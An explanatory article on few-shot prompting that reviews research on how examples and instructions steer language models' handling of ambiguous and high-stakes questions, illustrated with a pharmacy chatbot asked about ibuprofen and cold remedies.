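# Few-shot prompting to set how a language model answers ambiguous and high-stakes questions

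## What does it mean to set a model's behaviour with examples?

Few-shot prompting steers a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by placing a few worked examples before the question it has to answer. Each example (researchers also say "demonstration") pairs a sample question with the answer the developer would want. The model's answer to the real question then tends to resemble the sample answers. This doesn't involve retraining the model. The examples are just text, so they affect only conversations that include them.

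People first used few-shot prompting for tasks such as translation and arithmetic. They now also use it to set how a model behaves when a question is unclear or a bad answer could hurt someone. For example, a developer may want the model to keep a calm tone, name its sources, admit doubt, or ask the user a question before giving advice. The developer could instead describe this behaviour in an instruction. Many prompts combine instructions and examples, and it isn't clear what the examples add. It also isn't clear what a good example should contain, though common advice favours examples that show the reasoning behind an answer.

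### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model does one basic thing. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible like this:

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

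Here uᵢ is a token in the training text U, the model predicts it from the k tokens before it, and Θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A higher sum means the model gave more probability to the tokens that actually came next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

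A developer can change two parts of the formula. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, changes Θ. Prompting leaves Θ alone and changes the text to the right of the bar, on which the prediction depends. This text is called the prompt. The examples and the real question must fit together in the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. When examples in the prompt change a model's output without changing its weights, researchers call this in-context learning. Its drawback, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, is that the model doesn't keep what it picked up from the examples for the next call, so the developer has to send them again.

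Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, it may write an answer, but it may also write five more questions, because a list of questions is a likely piece of text. Developers therefore train it further, on instructions paired with good replies and on people's preferences between replies. The result is a post-trained model, which follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. A reasoning model has had still more training, which leads it to write out intermediate steps at length before it answers, even when nobody asks for them. Such text is called a chain of thought.

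Much of the classic evidence on few-shot prompting comes from base models, whose behaviour people could control almost only through the prompt. The assistants that the public uses today are post-trained, and the leading ones are reasoning models. A post-trained model already follows plain instructions and has its own default behaviours, so a result from 2020 may not apply to it.

Most assistants also run with a system prompt, text the developer places before the conversation and users normally don't see. Developers might use it to give the model a role or to keep it from swearing. It can contain instructions, examples or both, and it is the natural place for examples meant to shape every conversation.

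### From tasks to conduct

The standard terms go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a base model, under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt added a single example. A few-shot prompt contained as many examples as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. Context windows are now far larger, but "few-shot" usually means a handful of examples.

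Few-shot prompting was attractive because it needed far fewer labelled examples than fine-tuning, which typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands for a single task. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last figure was at least as good as any fine-tuned model had achieved without looking things up. OpenAI had already tested in 2019 whether a model could pick up tasks from its prompt, but that model answered only 4% of another set of questions correctly. Brown and colleagues showed that the method improved steeply with the size of the model.

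Users soon noticed that a prompt could set a model's manner as well as its task. The blog post *GPT-3* (July 2020) reports a small experiment in which the model was given the same invented story title and writer's name each time, and only the line above them changed. Under "Here is an award winning short story", GPT-3 produced fairly literary openings. Under a line that placed the story on a fan-fiction site, its prose was plainer and had more mistakes. The evidence is anecdotal, since it rests on five stories per line and one reader's judgement, and the prompts contained framing rather than examples. But it is an early sign that the model took its style, and even its level of competence, from the prompt.

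When asked how many eyes the sun has, GPT-3 replied that the sun has one eye. To stop it from answering nonsense questions like this, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added a short instruction and two examples in which an AI responds to a nonsense question with "yo be real". *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a follow-up with thirteen examples, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 then gave the "yo be real" reply to 14 of 15 new nonsense questions (the exception was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?") and treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible. The examples changed whether GPT-3 answered a question without teaching it anything about the sun.

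*TruthfulQA* (2021) measured this more carefully with 817 questions that invite popular myths and misconceptions as answers. Human judges graded answers from the same GPT-3 model under different prompts. With six ordinary question-and-answer examples, 20.4% of its answers were true. With three examples in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and no instruction to behave like one, 12.5% were true. A third prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, followed by much the same ordinary examples. With that prompt, 58.1% of the answers were true.

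That last jump came mainly from GPT-3 saying less, since the judges counted "I have no comment" as true. With the added instruction, the share of answers that gave the reader any real information dropped from 97.6% to 63.3%, and the share both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The 20.4% is also hard to compare with the other scores, because 437 of the benchmark's questions were filtered against GPT-3 with those same ordinary examples, which lowers its score under that prompt in particular. But the three conspiracy examples did make the model less truthful, since the prompts rank in the same order on the 380 unfiltered questions, with average truth scores of 0.157 for the conspiracy examples, 0.284 for the ordinary ones and 0.595 for the added instruction.

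GPT-3 has long been superseded, and none of these numbers applies to current systems. However, Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) still recommends using examples to set tone and format, because they "show rather than tell".

### Ambiguous questions and high-stakes questions

A query is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings and those readings call for different answers. The second half of the definition matters, because nearly every question is vague in some way that changes nothing. A query is high-stakes when a wrong answer can do real harm, for instance to someone's health or savings. Neither property implies the other. "How far is it to Cambridge?" is ambiguous between England and Massachusetts, and usually not much hangs on it. "How many 200 mg ibuprofen tablets can an adult take in a day?" is perfectly clear, and a wrong number could put someone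 in hospital. (For most such tablets the limit is six in 24 hours, according to the NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page from Britain's National Health Service.)

Ambiguity about the task is a different kind of ambiguity, though the two are easily confused. Brown and colleagues give the example of the request "make a table of world records for the 200m dash". A person might wonder which columns the table should have, or whether to include junior records. The developer knows what the table should look like, and one sample table can resolve most of the ambiguity.

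Ambiguity in the question is harder to resolve with examples because the missing information is a fact about the user, such as which medicine they have at home, and examples written beforehand can't contain it. Examples can at most show the model whether to guess the most likely meaning, cover all the possible meanings, or ask the user. Evidence that examples clarify what a developer wants therefore doesn't yet show that they help a model respond to a user who has left something out.

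### A question about a cold

Suppose that a pharmacy runs a chatbot, and a user writes: "I took ibuprofen this morning. Can I take something for my cold tonight?"

The answer depends on what the user means by "something". If it means paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* says that it is safe to take with ibuprofen. If it means a cold remedy, the user needs to read the label first, because some contain ibuprofen or another non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), such as aspirin or naproxen. The NHS's *Taking ibuprofen and codeine with other medicines and herbal supplements* names two such products, Nurofen Cold & Flu and Beechams Powders. If it means more ibuprofen, the answer depends on timing and dose. The NHS advises waiting at least four hours between doses of ordinary tablets and taking them no more than three times a day, so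 an evening dose may be fine, depending on what else the user took in between. If it means a decongestant for a blocked nose, the NHS tells people with high blood pressure, and anyone taking other medicines, to ask a pharmacist or doctor first.

So the readings do call for different answers, and the stakes are real, though higher for some people than others. According to the NHS, one extra dose of ibuprofen is unlikely to cause problems, and most people who send this message will come to no harm whatever they take. But *Ibuprofen*, a page from the US government's health information service MedlinePlus, warns that taking two products with the same active ingredient can cause an overdose, and that NSAIDs can cause ulcers and bleeding that are sometimes fatal. The risk is higher for older people, heavy drinkers and people in poor health, and a chatbot can't tell from the message whether its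 writer is one of them. Refusing to help would leave most people without an answer they could have used safely, but simply saying yes would occasionally put someone in serious danger.

A developer could handle this with an instruction in the system prompt:

> If a question about medicines could mean more than one thing, and the safe answer depends on the meaning, ask the user which they mean before you advise. Explain the risk briefly. Suggest asking a pharmacist if the user is unsure.

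Or the developer could leave that out and put in one example. Its sample question might be "I had two paracetamol at lunch. Is a cold and flu sachet OK before bed?", with this as the sample answer:

> It depends on the sachet. Some cold remedies already contain paracetamol, so taking both could give you too much. Which one do you have? If you can't tell from the label what's in it, a pharmacist can check for you.

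The NHS's *Taking pseudoephedrine with other medicines and herbal supplements* supports the example's medical claim, giving the same warning about painkillers in cold remedies. The user's message about ibuprofen comes after the example, and the model answers that message. With luck, either prompt leads the model to ask which remedy the user means and to mention that some remedies contain ibuprofen or a related drug.

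Each prompt leaves a lot open. The instruction doesn't specify how unclear a question must be before the model should ask for clarification, whether one question is enough, or what length and tone the reply should have. The model would comply whether it withheld everything until the user replied or said straight away that paracetamol is fine. In 2022, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found a similar gap in a "yo be real" prompt. People say "yo be real" in response to nonsense, but also in response to sensible questions that they could hardly be expected to answer. Davis rewrote the prompt to allow a third reply, "I don't know", and added three examples.

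The example sets the length and tone of an answer but doesn't show which questions it applies to. It might apply only to paracetamol, or to cold remedies, medicines in general, or every question. It's also unclear whether every answer should begin with "It depends" or whether that wording was chance. The example doesn't show how to answer a clear question, like the one about the daily limit, where asking a question back would only annoy the user. Nor does it mention high blood pressure or other medicines, which a pharmacist would want to know about. In the nonsense experiment, both examples that began with "How" happened to be nonsense, and *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when the next question was "How does a computer hard drive work?" Including two sensible "How" questions in the prompt, about changing a tyre and how a radio works, was enough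 to get a proper answer.

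## What do examples tell a model that instructions do not?

An instruction such as "be cautious" doesn't specify how much risk should trigger caution. An example, like the one about the cold and flu sachet, shows how to answer one case but fits many possible rules. A developer who uses both relies on the model to combine them sensibly, so it matters how well models can work out the intended rule from each.

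### A test with two possible rules

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark that measures how well models and people work out which rule is intended. They label short sentences X or Y, and each sentence has two features that could decide the label. In "The hiker is in the meadow", the features are the subject (human or animal) and the location (indoors or outdoors). In other sentences, they are the gender of a pronoun and whether a religious leader is mentioned, or whether there is a proper noun and whether there is a negation. These three pairs give six tasks, one for each feature.

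The first experiment tested instructions. Each prompt contained two labelled examples that fitted two different rules. In one prompt, "The hawk is in the canyon" had the label X and "The director is in the museum" had the label Y, so X could stand for an animal or for an outdoor location. The model then had to label a sentence on which the rules disagreed. A sentence about a hiker in a meadow is Y under the animal rule and X under the location rule, so only an instruction that named the feature could settle the label. In one condition the instruction named it, for example "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". In the other, the words "category withheld" replaced the feature. Each model answered 720 prompts per condition, and 84 people answered one prompt each.

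When the instruction withheld the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. People got the negation task entirely right, however, perhaps because "not" stands out to human readers, though only a handful of people took each task. Some base models did worse than chance because they often produced letters other than X and Y. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and two post-trained versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did poorly, including davinci, the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion weights, and smaller post-trained models.

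The second experiment always withheld the category, so models and people had to infer the rule from the examples alone. They labelled twenty sentences in a row and saw the right answer after each one. Each model again received 720 prompts, and 96 people took part, 16 for each feature. For comparison, the researchers calculated the score of a "Bayesian oracle", an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features and then makes no mistakes.

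Here the two best post-trained models beat the human participants. People did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a large base model from AI21, and curie, a GPT-3 base model with 6.7 billion weights. Davinci did worse than curie despite being 26 times as large. T0++, which its developers had trained on many written task instructions, scored near chance even in the prompt format that suited it better. Every model fell well short of the oracle. The human scores may be a little low because labelling twenty such sentences is tiring, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the models superhuman.

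Post-training helped davinci a great deal but made curie worse, so the good results needed both size and the right training. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that post-training helped davinci because the data included ambiguous instructions with examples. To test this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 overall and outperformed it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. A model can therefore apparently learn in training to use examples to choose between rules. All of these models are now obsolete, and current ones may well do better.

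After twenty examples, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. The models could sometimes identify it when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the other features, even though they were labelling the sentences well. At least for those models, asking what rule they were following was a poor way to check what they had picked up from the examples.

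### Counting the rules that remain

AmbiBench has only one rival to the true rule, and it's easy to work out how quickly examples eliminate it. Suppose that each rule sorts questions into two equal halves, that the two are independent, and that the labels are arbitrary, so X could stand for either half. The first example can't eliminate the rival, because whatever label it carries, the rival can be read as giving the same one. After that, the rival has to keep matching. If an animal outdoors got an X, the next sentence must be another animal outdoors or a human indoors for both rules to remain possible. Each new example has a probability of 1/2 of being like that, so the rival survives k examples with probability

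P(k) = 2^−(k−1)

If two binary features vary independently and each value is equally likely, the chance that the examples fail to show which feature determines the label is 1/2 after two examples, 1/4 after three and 1/16 after five. The second AmbiBench experiment meets these assumptions, since the researchers randomised both features and the labels. An oracle that guesses only in that 1 case in 16 would label the sixth sentence correctly about 97% of the time.

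Real questions differ in many more ways, such as length, topic, wording and who seems to be asking. With ten independent rival rules, the expected number left after five examples is 10 × 1/16, or about 0.6. The chance that at least one is left is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. So about half the time, even an ideal learner couldn't identify the rule from five randomly chosen examples. Eight examples reduce the expected number of rivals to about 0.08.

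The figures are slightly better for conduct, because the labels aren't arbitrary. If the choice is between answering and asking a question back, a rival rule might be "ask if the message mentions paracetamol", and we can ignore the reverse, "ask unless it mentions paracetamol". Each rival then has a 2^−k chance of fitting all k examples, so after five examples, an average of about 0.3 of the ten rivals remain.

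All this assumes that the rivals are independent of the true rule in the questions from which the examples come, and a developer can easily break that assumption without noticing. Someone who writes five examples in one sitting might make every unclear question short and about painkillers, and every clear question long and about something else. If a rival matches the true rule on a share a of such questions, and the labels are again arbitrary, its chance of surviving becomes

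P(k) = a^k + (1 − a)^k

For a = 1/2 this is the earlier formula. For a = 0.9, the rival survives five examples 59% of the time instead of 6%, so about six out of ten such rivals would remain. It would take 27 examples to bring each rival's chance of surviving below 1 in 16. If the rival matches perfectly, more examples of the same sort never help.

Tamkin and colleagues show this happening in a more realistic task. They asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage folders, called buckets, on Amazon's cloud service. The prompt contained two examples, both for people with Japanese names and both placing the bucket in a Japanese data region. These examples fit both the rule "always use this region" and the rule "choose a region to suit the name". When the next request was for someone with a non-Japanese name, such as Margaret Richards, the model sometimes switched to another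 region. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Such a mistake would be hard to spot in a long command. Adding one example that paired a name of another origin with the Japanese region made the model nearly perfect on other names of that origin. Unlike another example with a Japanese name, the added example fits only the first rule.

If a developer's ambiguous example questions are all about paracetamol, adding one clear paracetamol question with a direct answer would help more than adding several more ambiguous ones.

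### Models have leanings of their own

When examples fit more than one rule, a language model may favour one rule over the others. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave the base model davinci and the post-trained model text-davinci-002 sixteen examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could depend on sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length or punctuation. When the task was to compare two texts, davinci tended to rely on shallow features, such as how many words the texts shared, while text-davinci-002 relied on their meaning.

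Such leanings explain how a handful of examples can work, but they cause problems when they don't match what the developer wants. Si and colleagues tried several ways to steer the models towards the less usual feature, including adding an instruction that named it and replacing eight of the sixteen examples with ones that only that feature could explain. Before either change, text-davinci-002 followed the less usual feature in 30.5% of its answers. The instruction raised this by 24.2 percentage points and the new examples by 21.1. An ideal learner would have needed only one of the new examples, but after eight the model still followed the more usual feature nearly half the time.

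For the base model, davinci, the examples added 18.6 points and the instruction took away 2.4. This is one reason early advice, written for base models, emphasized examples so much.

The averages hide large differences between features. In one of the tasks that compare two sentences, an instruction to go by the presence of a negation moved text-davinci-002 by 28.7 points, while examples moved it by only 0.7. For the number of shared words, the instruction produced a loss of 3.8 points and the examples a gain of 12.7. Each figure rests on three sets of prompts, so the exact sizes mean little, but neither method was reliably better. On average, the largest gain for this model, 33.8 points, came from adding a short reason to every example, which in effect puts part of the instruction in each one.

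### Better instructions or better examples?

In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues at Google (2024) compared improving the instruction with improving the examples. They used more than twenty tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language tasks that were difficult for models at the time. They began with the instruction "Let's think step by step." One group of methods had a stronger model rewrite the instruction repeatedly. Another searched for the best set of three examples, drawn from questions the model had already answered correctly, along with its written reasoning. Each search could test 32 prompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the rewriting method that did best on PaLM 2, and for examples picked at random or by search.

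| Model and instruction | No examples | Three random examples | Three examples found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, original instruction | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| PaLM 2, rewritten instruction | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, original instruction | 75.1 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewritten instruction | 80.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 |

On PaLM 2, well-chosen examples with the plain instruction did better than random examples with the rewritten instruction. Improving both worked best, and not only because it used more tests. When Wan and colleagues divided 32 tests between instructions and examples, every split they tried did better than using all 32 on one.

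The examples seem to have helped by giving the model a layout to copy. In one puzzle, dancers swap partners several times and the model has to work out who ends up with whom. Accuracy rose from 38% to 86% when the prompt included an example that listed the new pairs after every swap. Rewritten instructions often described the same steps, but the model didn't follow them as closely.

Some of the benefit of "better instructions" came from examples, because the rewriting methods often copied sample questions into the instruction. One such prompt, for a task about the order of adjectives, scored 84.5%. It scored 80.5% with only the copied examples and 71.0% without them.

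There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. First, adding the best examples to the rewritten instruction gained 9.2 points on PaLM 2 but only 4.1 on the stronger Gemini 1.5 Flash, and today's models are far stronger than either. Second, the tasks had right answers, so a program could score thousands of attempts and keep the examples that worked, but a developer who wants a chatbot to be tactful about a user's drinking has no right answers to score against.

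Examples made little difference to whether models followed a required answer format in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025), although showing the format is supposed to be what examples are good at. Lim and Lim gave 20 post-trained models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only a letter, a number or a Roman numeral, depending on how the options were labelled. The right option under the wrong kind of label counted as a mistake. With three examples in the required format, 15 of the 20 models improved, but the average gain was only about 3 points for letters and for Roman numerals, and there was none for numbers. None of these changes was statistically significant.

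The effect of examples varied widely between models, though. One of the largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, gave a permitted Roman numeral 11% of the time without examples and 83% with them. Two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family stayed near zero. Three examples nearly solved the problem for some models, so an average over 20 models is a poor guide to any one of them. Lim and Lim used only openly available models, compressed to run on a single graphics card, so their results may not carry over to the leading systems.

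*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) tested an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, on 42 tasks with and without a recorded demonstration. The agent passed 31 tasks in every condition. It passed three only with a demonstration, which showed it routes through the interface that it hadn't found by itself. On two tasks it succeeded without help but failed when given a demonstration as a plain list of actions. In two more, the demonstration contained coordinates or colours that didn't fit the new task. A capable agent usually didn't need an example, and benefited mainly when the example contained a fact it lacked.

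### When the two disagree

A prompt can instruct a model to ask for clarification when a question is unclear, but also include five examples in which the assistant answers unclear questions straight away. Will the model follow the instruction or the examples?

Early work suggested that models follow examples over instructions. *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, a survey by Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which models relied heavily on examples and ignored detailed task definitions once examples were available. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) describes tests on three fairly small models trained with task definitions. Removing the extra detail about inputs and outputs, which made up 44% of the definitions' text, hardly changed the models' performance. Wan and colleagues tested a model on spotting sarcasm, a task where step-by-step reasoning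 was known to be unhelpful. The instruction said to reason in steps, but the best examples gave the answer immediately. The model followed the examples, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%. The examples showed a better method than the instruction in this case, but the model would presumably have copied bad examples too.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, offer a theory of why examples might win. They treat the prompt as evidence about which task, out of those the model met in training, the developer has in mind. Let t* be the intended task, t a rival, i the instruction, and (xₙ, yₙ) the question and answer in example n. Leaving aside the evidence in the new question itself, the odds in favour of the rival are

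P(t | prompt) / P(t* | prompt) = [P(t) / P(t*)] × [P(i | t) / P(i | t*)] × Πₙ [P(xₙ, yₙ | t) / P(xₙ, yₙ | t*)]

The instruction changes the odds between the intended task and a rival only once, however often the developer repeats it, while each example changes them again. Suppose the instruction multiplies the odds in favor of the rival by 1,000, and each example divides them by four. Five examples then cancel the instruction, since 4⁵ is 1,024, and ten outweigh it by a factor of about 1,000. Tong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error from rival tasks shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the rival hardest to tell apart from the intended task. An example that fits both tasks equally well leaves the odds unchanged, which is why correlated examples don't help here either.

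Some evidence fits this picture. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, replaced the descriptions in prompts with jumbled words, and with enough examples the models eventually did as well as they had with the original wording. But the theory treats an instruction as just another clue to a familiar task, and developers post-train models specifically to obey instructions. (Whether the two even produce the same representation inside a model is a separate question, which *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examines.)

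*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) is the most direct test of post-trained models. In its conversations, the user tells the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as answering in a particular language or adopting a persona, but the assistant's earlier replies, which the researchers wrote in advance, all show a different pattern. Across 16 instructions and up to 50 of these replies, the 13 models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. These rates had little relation to the models' scores on standard tests of ability. The results are hard to reconcile with any general claim that examples beat instructions, or the reverse. A developer therefore has to test the particular model and can't assume that a more capable one will be safer in this respect.

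A few contrary examples may be enough to override an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model to treat one word as another, for example to read "letter" as "mouse", and then asked it to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word (here, "letter") from 0% to 59%. But when a sentence using "mouse" in the ordinary way came between the instruction and the sentence to complete, "mouse" again became more probable than "letter". Without the instruction, such sentences had almost no effect. The study tested one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without letting it reason before answering, and the instruction was unusual. The contrary sentence also always came after the instruction, so its position may have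 given it extra weight.

Camassa and Shiller's setup resembles an ordinary long conversation, because a chatbot's earlier replies stay in the context window. If a pharmacy's chatbot has answered ten clear questions directly, those replies are ten examples of answering without asking for clarification. When a customer then asks an unclear question, the examples work against the instruction to ask for clarification, even if the developer put no examples in the system prompt.

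## How do examples change what the model writes?

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so any effect they have on the next answer must come from how the model processes the text in its context window. Some researchers explain this effect statistically, treating the model's output as an inference about what kind of text it is continuing. Others look for the parts of the model that produce the effect. Both approaches bear on a practical question for developers, whether examples can teach a model a new way of behaving or only bring out one it already has.

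### A guess about the kind of text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain how GPT-3 can follow the pattern in a prompt that doesn't resemble the ordinary documents it learned from. For example, when the prompt was "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", even though an ordinary biography doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name.

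Their explanation is that predicting ordinary documents already takes the necessary skill. To predict the next sentence of a biography, a model has to pick up from the earlier sentences that the text is a biography. The same skill lets it pick up what the examples in a prompt have in common. Its prediction is then an average over the tasks that the examples might illustrate:

P(y | x, D) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) P(t | D)

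Here D stands for the examples, x for the new question, y for a possible answer and t for a task. Each task implies some probability for the answer, and the model weights it by how probable the task is, given the examples. (Strictly speaking, the new question is also evidence about the task.)

Suppose that a model's training data contained just two kinds of adviser. The confident adviser answers 80% of unclear questions and responds to the other 20% with a clarifying question. The cautious adviser does the reverse. Confident advisers are much more common, so without examples the model has only a 10% chance of responding as the cautious adviser. A developer then adds examples in which the assistant asks a clarifying question. Each example is four times as likely to come from the cautious adviser, so it multiplies the odds of that adviser by four.

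| Examples that ask a question back | Probability of the cautious adviser | Probability that the model asks back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |

The second example adds about 20 percentage points and the fifth adds less than two. No number of examples can raise the last column above 80%, because even the cautious adviser asks back only 80% of the time. If this account is right, examples affect which adviser the model imitates but not how that adviser behaves. A contrary example also cancels a good one, so three examples that ask and one that answers straight away leave the model at 58%, the same as two good examples.

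The model may also take on traits that no example showed. If cautious advisers in the training data tend to write long replies or recommend seeing a doctor, a model that imitates a cautious adviser will pick up those habits too. This could be why three examples in the voice of a conspiracy theorist made GPT-3 less truthful across the many subjects in TruthfulQA.

An example that pairs a clear question with a direct answer also helps. Suppose the cautious adviser answers clear questions directly 90% of the time, while an anxious adviser asks a clarifying question 90% of the time even when the question is clear. One such example then multiplies the odds that the adviser is the cautious one rather than the anxious one by nine.

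Xie and colleagues proved, as Tong and colleagues later did, that the weight on rival tasks shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The hard part of their proof was handling the unnatural jumps between examples, which add misleading evidence about the task. Under the paper's assumptions, the predictions approach the best possible ones as long as each example provides more information about the task than the jump obscures. Longer examples help, and both the sample questions and the sample answers can provide this information.

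To test the theory, the researchers made up an artificial language with five "concepts", each a set of tendencies for which token follows which. They trained small models to predict about 10 million tokens of it. The models could then learn from examples in a prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. This ability disappeared when all the training documents came from one concept. It also failed when the prompts followed five new concepts absent from the training text. In this small experiment, at least, examples could select a task the model already knew but couldn't teach it a new one. In some settings, a few examples led to lower accuracy than none, perhaps because the unusual layout of the prompt itself interfered with the model's predictions.

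The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes how later theorists extended the account, but real language models don't follow the formula exactly. The example of the two advisers shows one way to check. After two examples, the model asks back with a probability of 58.4%. If it then writes the third example itself and asks a question, the probability that it asks in the next answer rises to 72.6%. If it answers straight away, the probability falls to 38.5%. Weighted by how likely each case is, these average 58.4% again. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and proper Bayesian updating always has it when the order of the examples carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it, and so aren't Bayesian in the strict sense. The order of the examples also affects real models, though it makes no difference to the advisers.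 The account is best treated as a useful approximation.

### Do the sample answers have to be right?

If examples only help the model recognise a task, it may not matter much whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this with six models, the largest being GPT-3, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text or answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally held sixteen examples. In one condition, they replaced the correct answers with ones chosen at random from the possible answers.

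"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and scores fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. When every sample answer was wrong, the model GPT-J still kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

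Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the sample texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted a label from a text in the usual way. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the texts and the possible answers looked like. That makes sense if the models could already do the task. A list of film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", is recognisably about sentiment even if half the marks are wrong.

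Unlike random answers, flipped answers consistently support a different task, because every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that small models kept using the labels in their ordinary sense, while large models could follow the flipped examples. Large models could also handle meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". With such labels, the largest could even learn to classify inputs by a linear rule, one that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. It's hard to describe learning such a rule as recognising a familiar kind of document.

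*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models from the LLaMA and Falcon families usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even at the largest number of examples tested. Together, these results suggest that models learn from the pairing of questions and answers, but learn more easily when it agrees with what they picked up in training. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, because a flipped task may start with a low probability and need more evidence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that quick adaptation to new labels also fits Bayesian learning.

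The distinction between selecting a behaviour and learning one is therefore less sharp than it seems. A model that has learned about sentiment and reversal may be able to combine them to do a task it wasn't trained on. A post-trained model can already do most of what a developer wants from a careful assistant, such as hedging or asking what the user means, so selection could be enough. A house rule that departs from common practice is more like a flipped label. Wei and colleagues also found that post-training on instructions made models better at learning new pairings but strengthened their existing associations even more. If conduct works the same way, a post-trained assistant could be harder to move away from its defaults than a base model.

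The answers in examples of conduct matter, even though a model in Min and colleagues' tasks could recognise what to do without a single correct answer. When a developer wants the model to ask questions back, the sample answer shows that behaviour, and the question above it may give no hint of it. If half the sample answers ask a question, with no pattern to which do, the two-adviser calculation favours neither adviser. If Min and colleagues' result carries over to examples of conduct at all, a factual error in a sample answer may do little harm to the style the example is there to show, though a model could still repeat the error.

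### Copying, and representing a task

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text. Each layer adds to these numbers. Most information that moves between tokens goes through attention heads, small components that carry it from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all.

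The first well-known proposal for how attention heads learn from a prompt was the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. As Yin and Steinhardt (2025) describe it in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, when a token appears a second time, the head attends to whatever followed it the first time and makes that more likely to come next. If a prompt has mentioned "Beechams Powders" and the text reaches "Beechams" again, an induction head makes "Powders" more likely. Olsson and colleagues found that in very small models, induction heads appeared during training at about the same time as the ability to use earlier text. Removing the heads impaired that ability.

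Induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt, plausibly explain why a model repeats the wording of its examples, but copying alone can't explain every effect of examples. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, and then gives Egypt, the model answers "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

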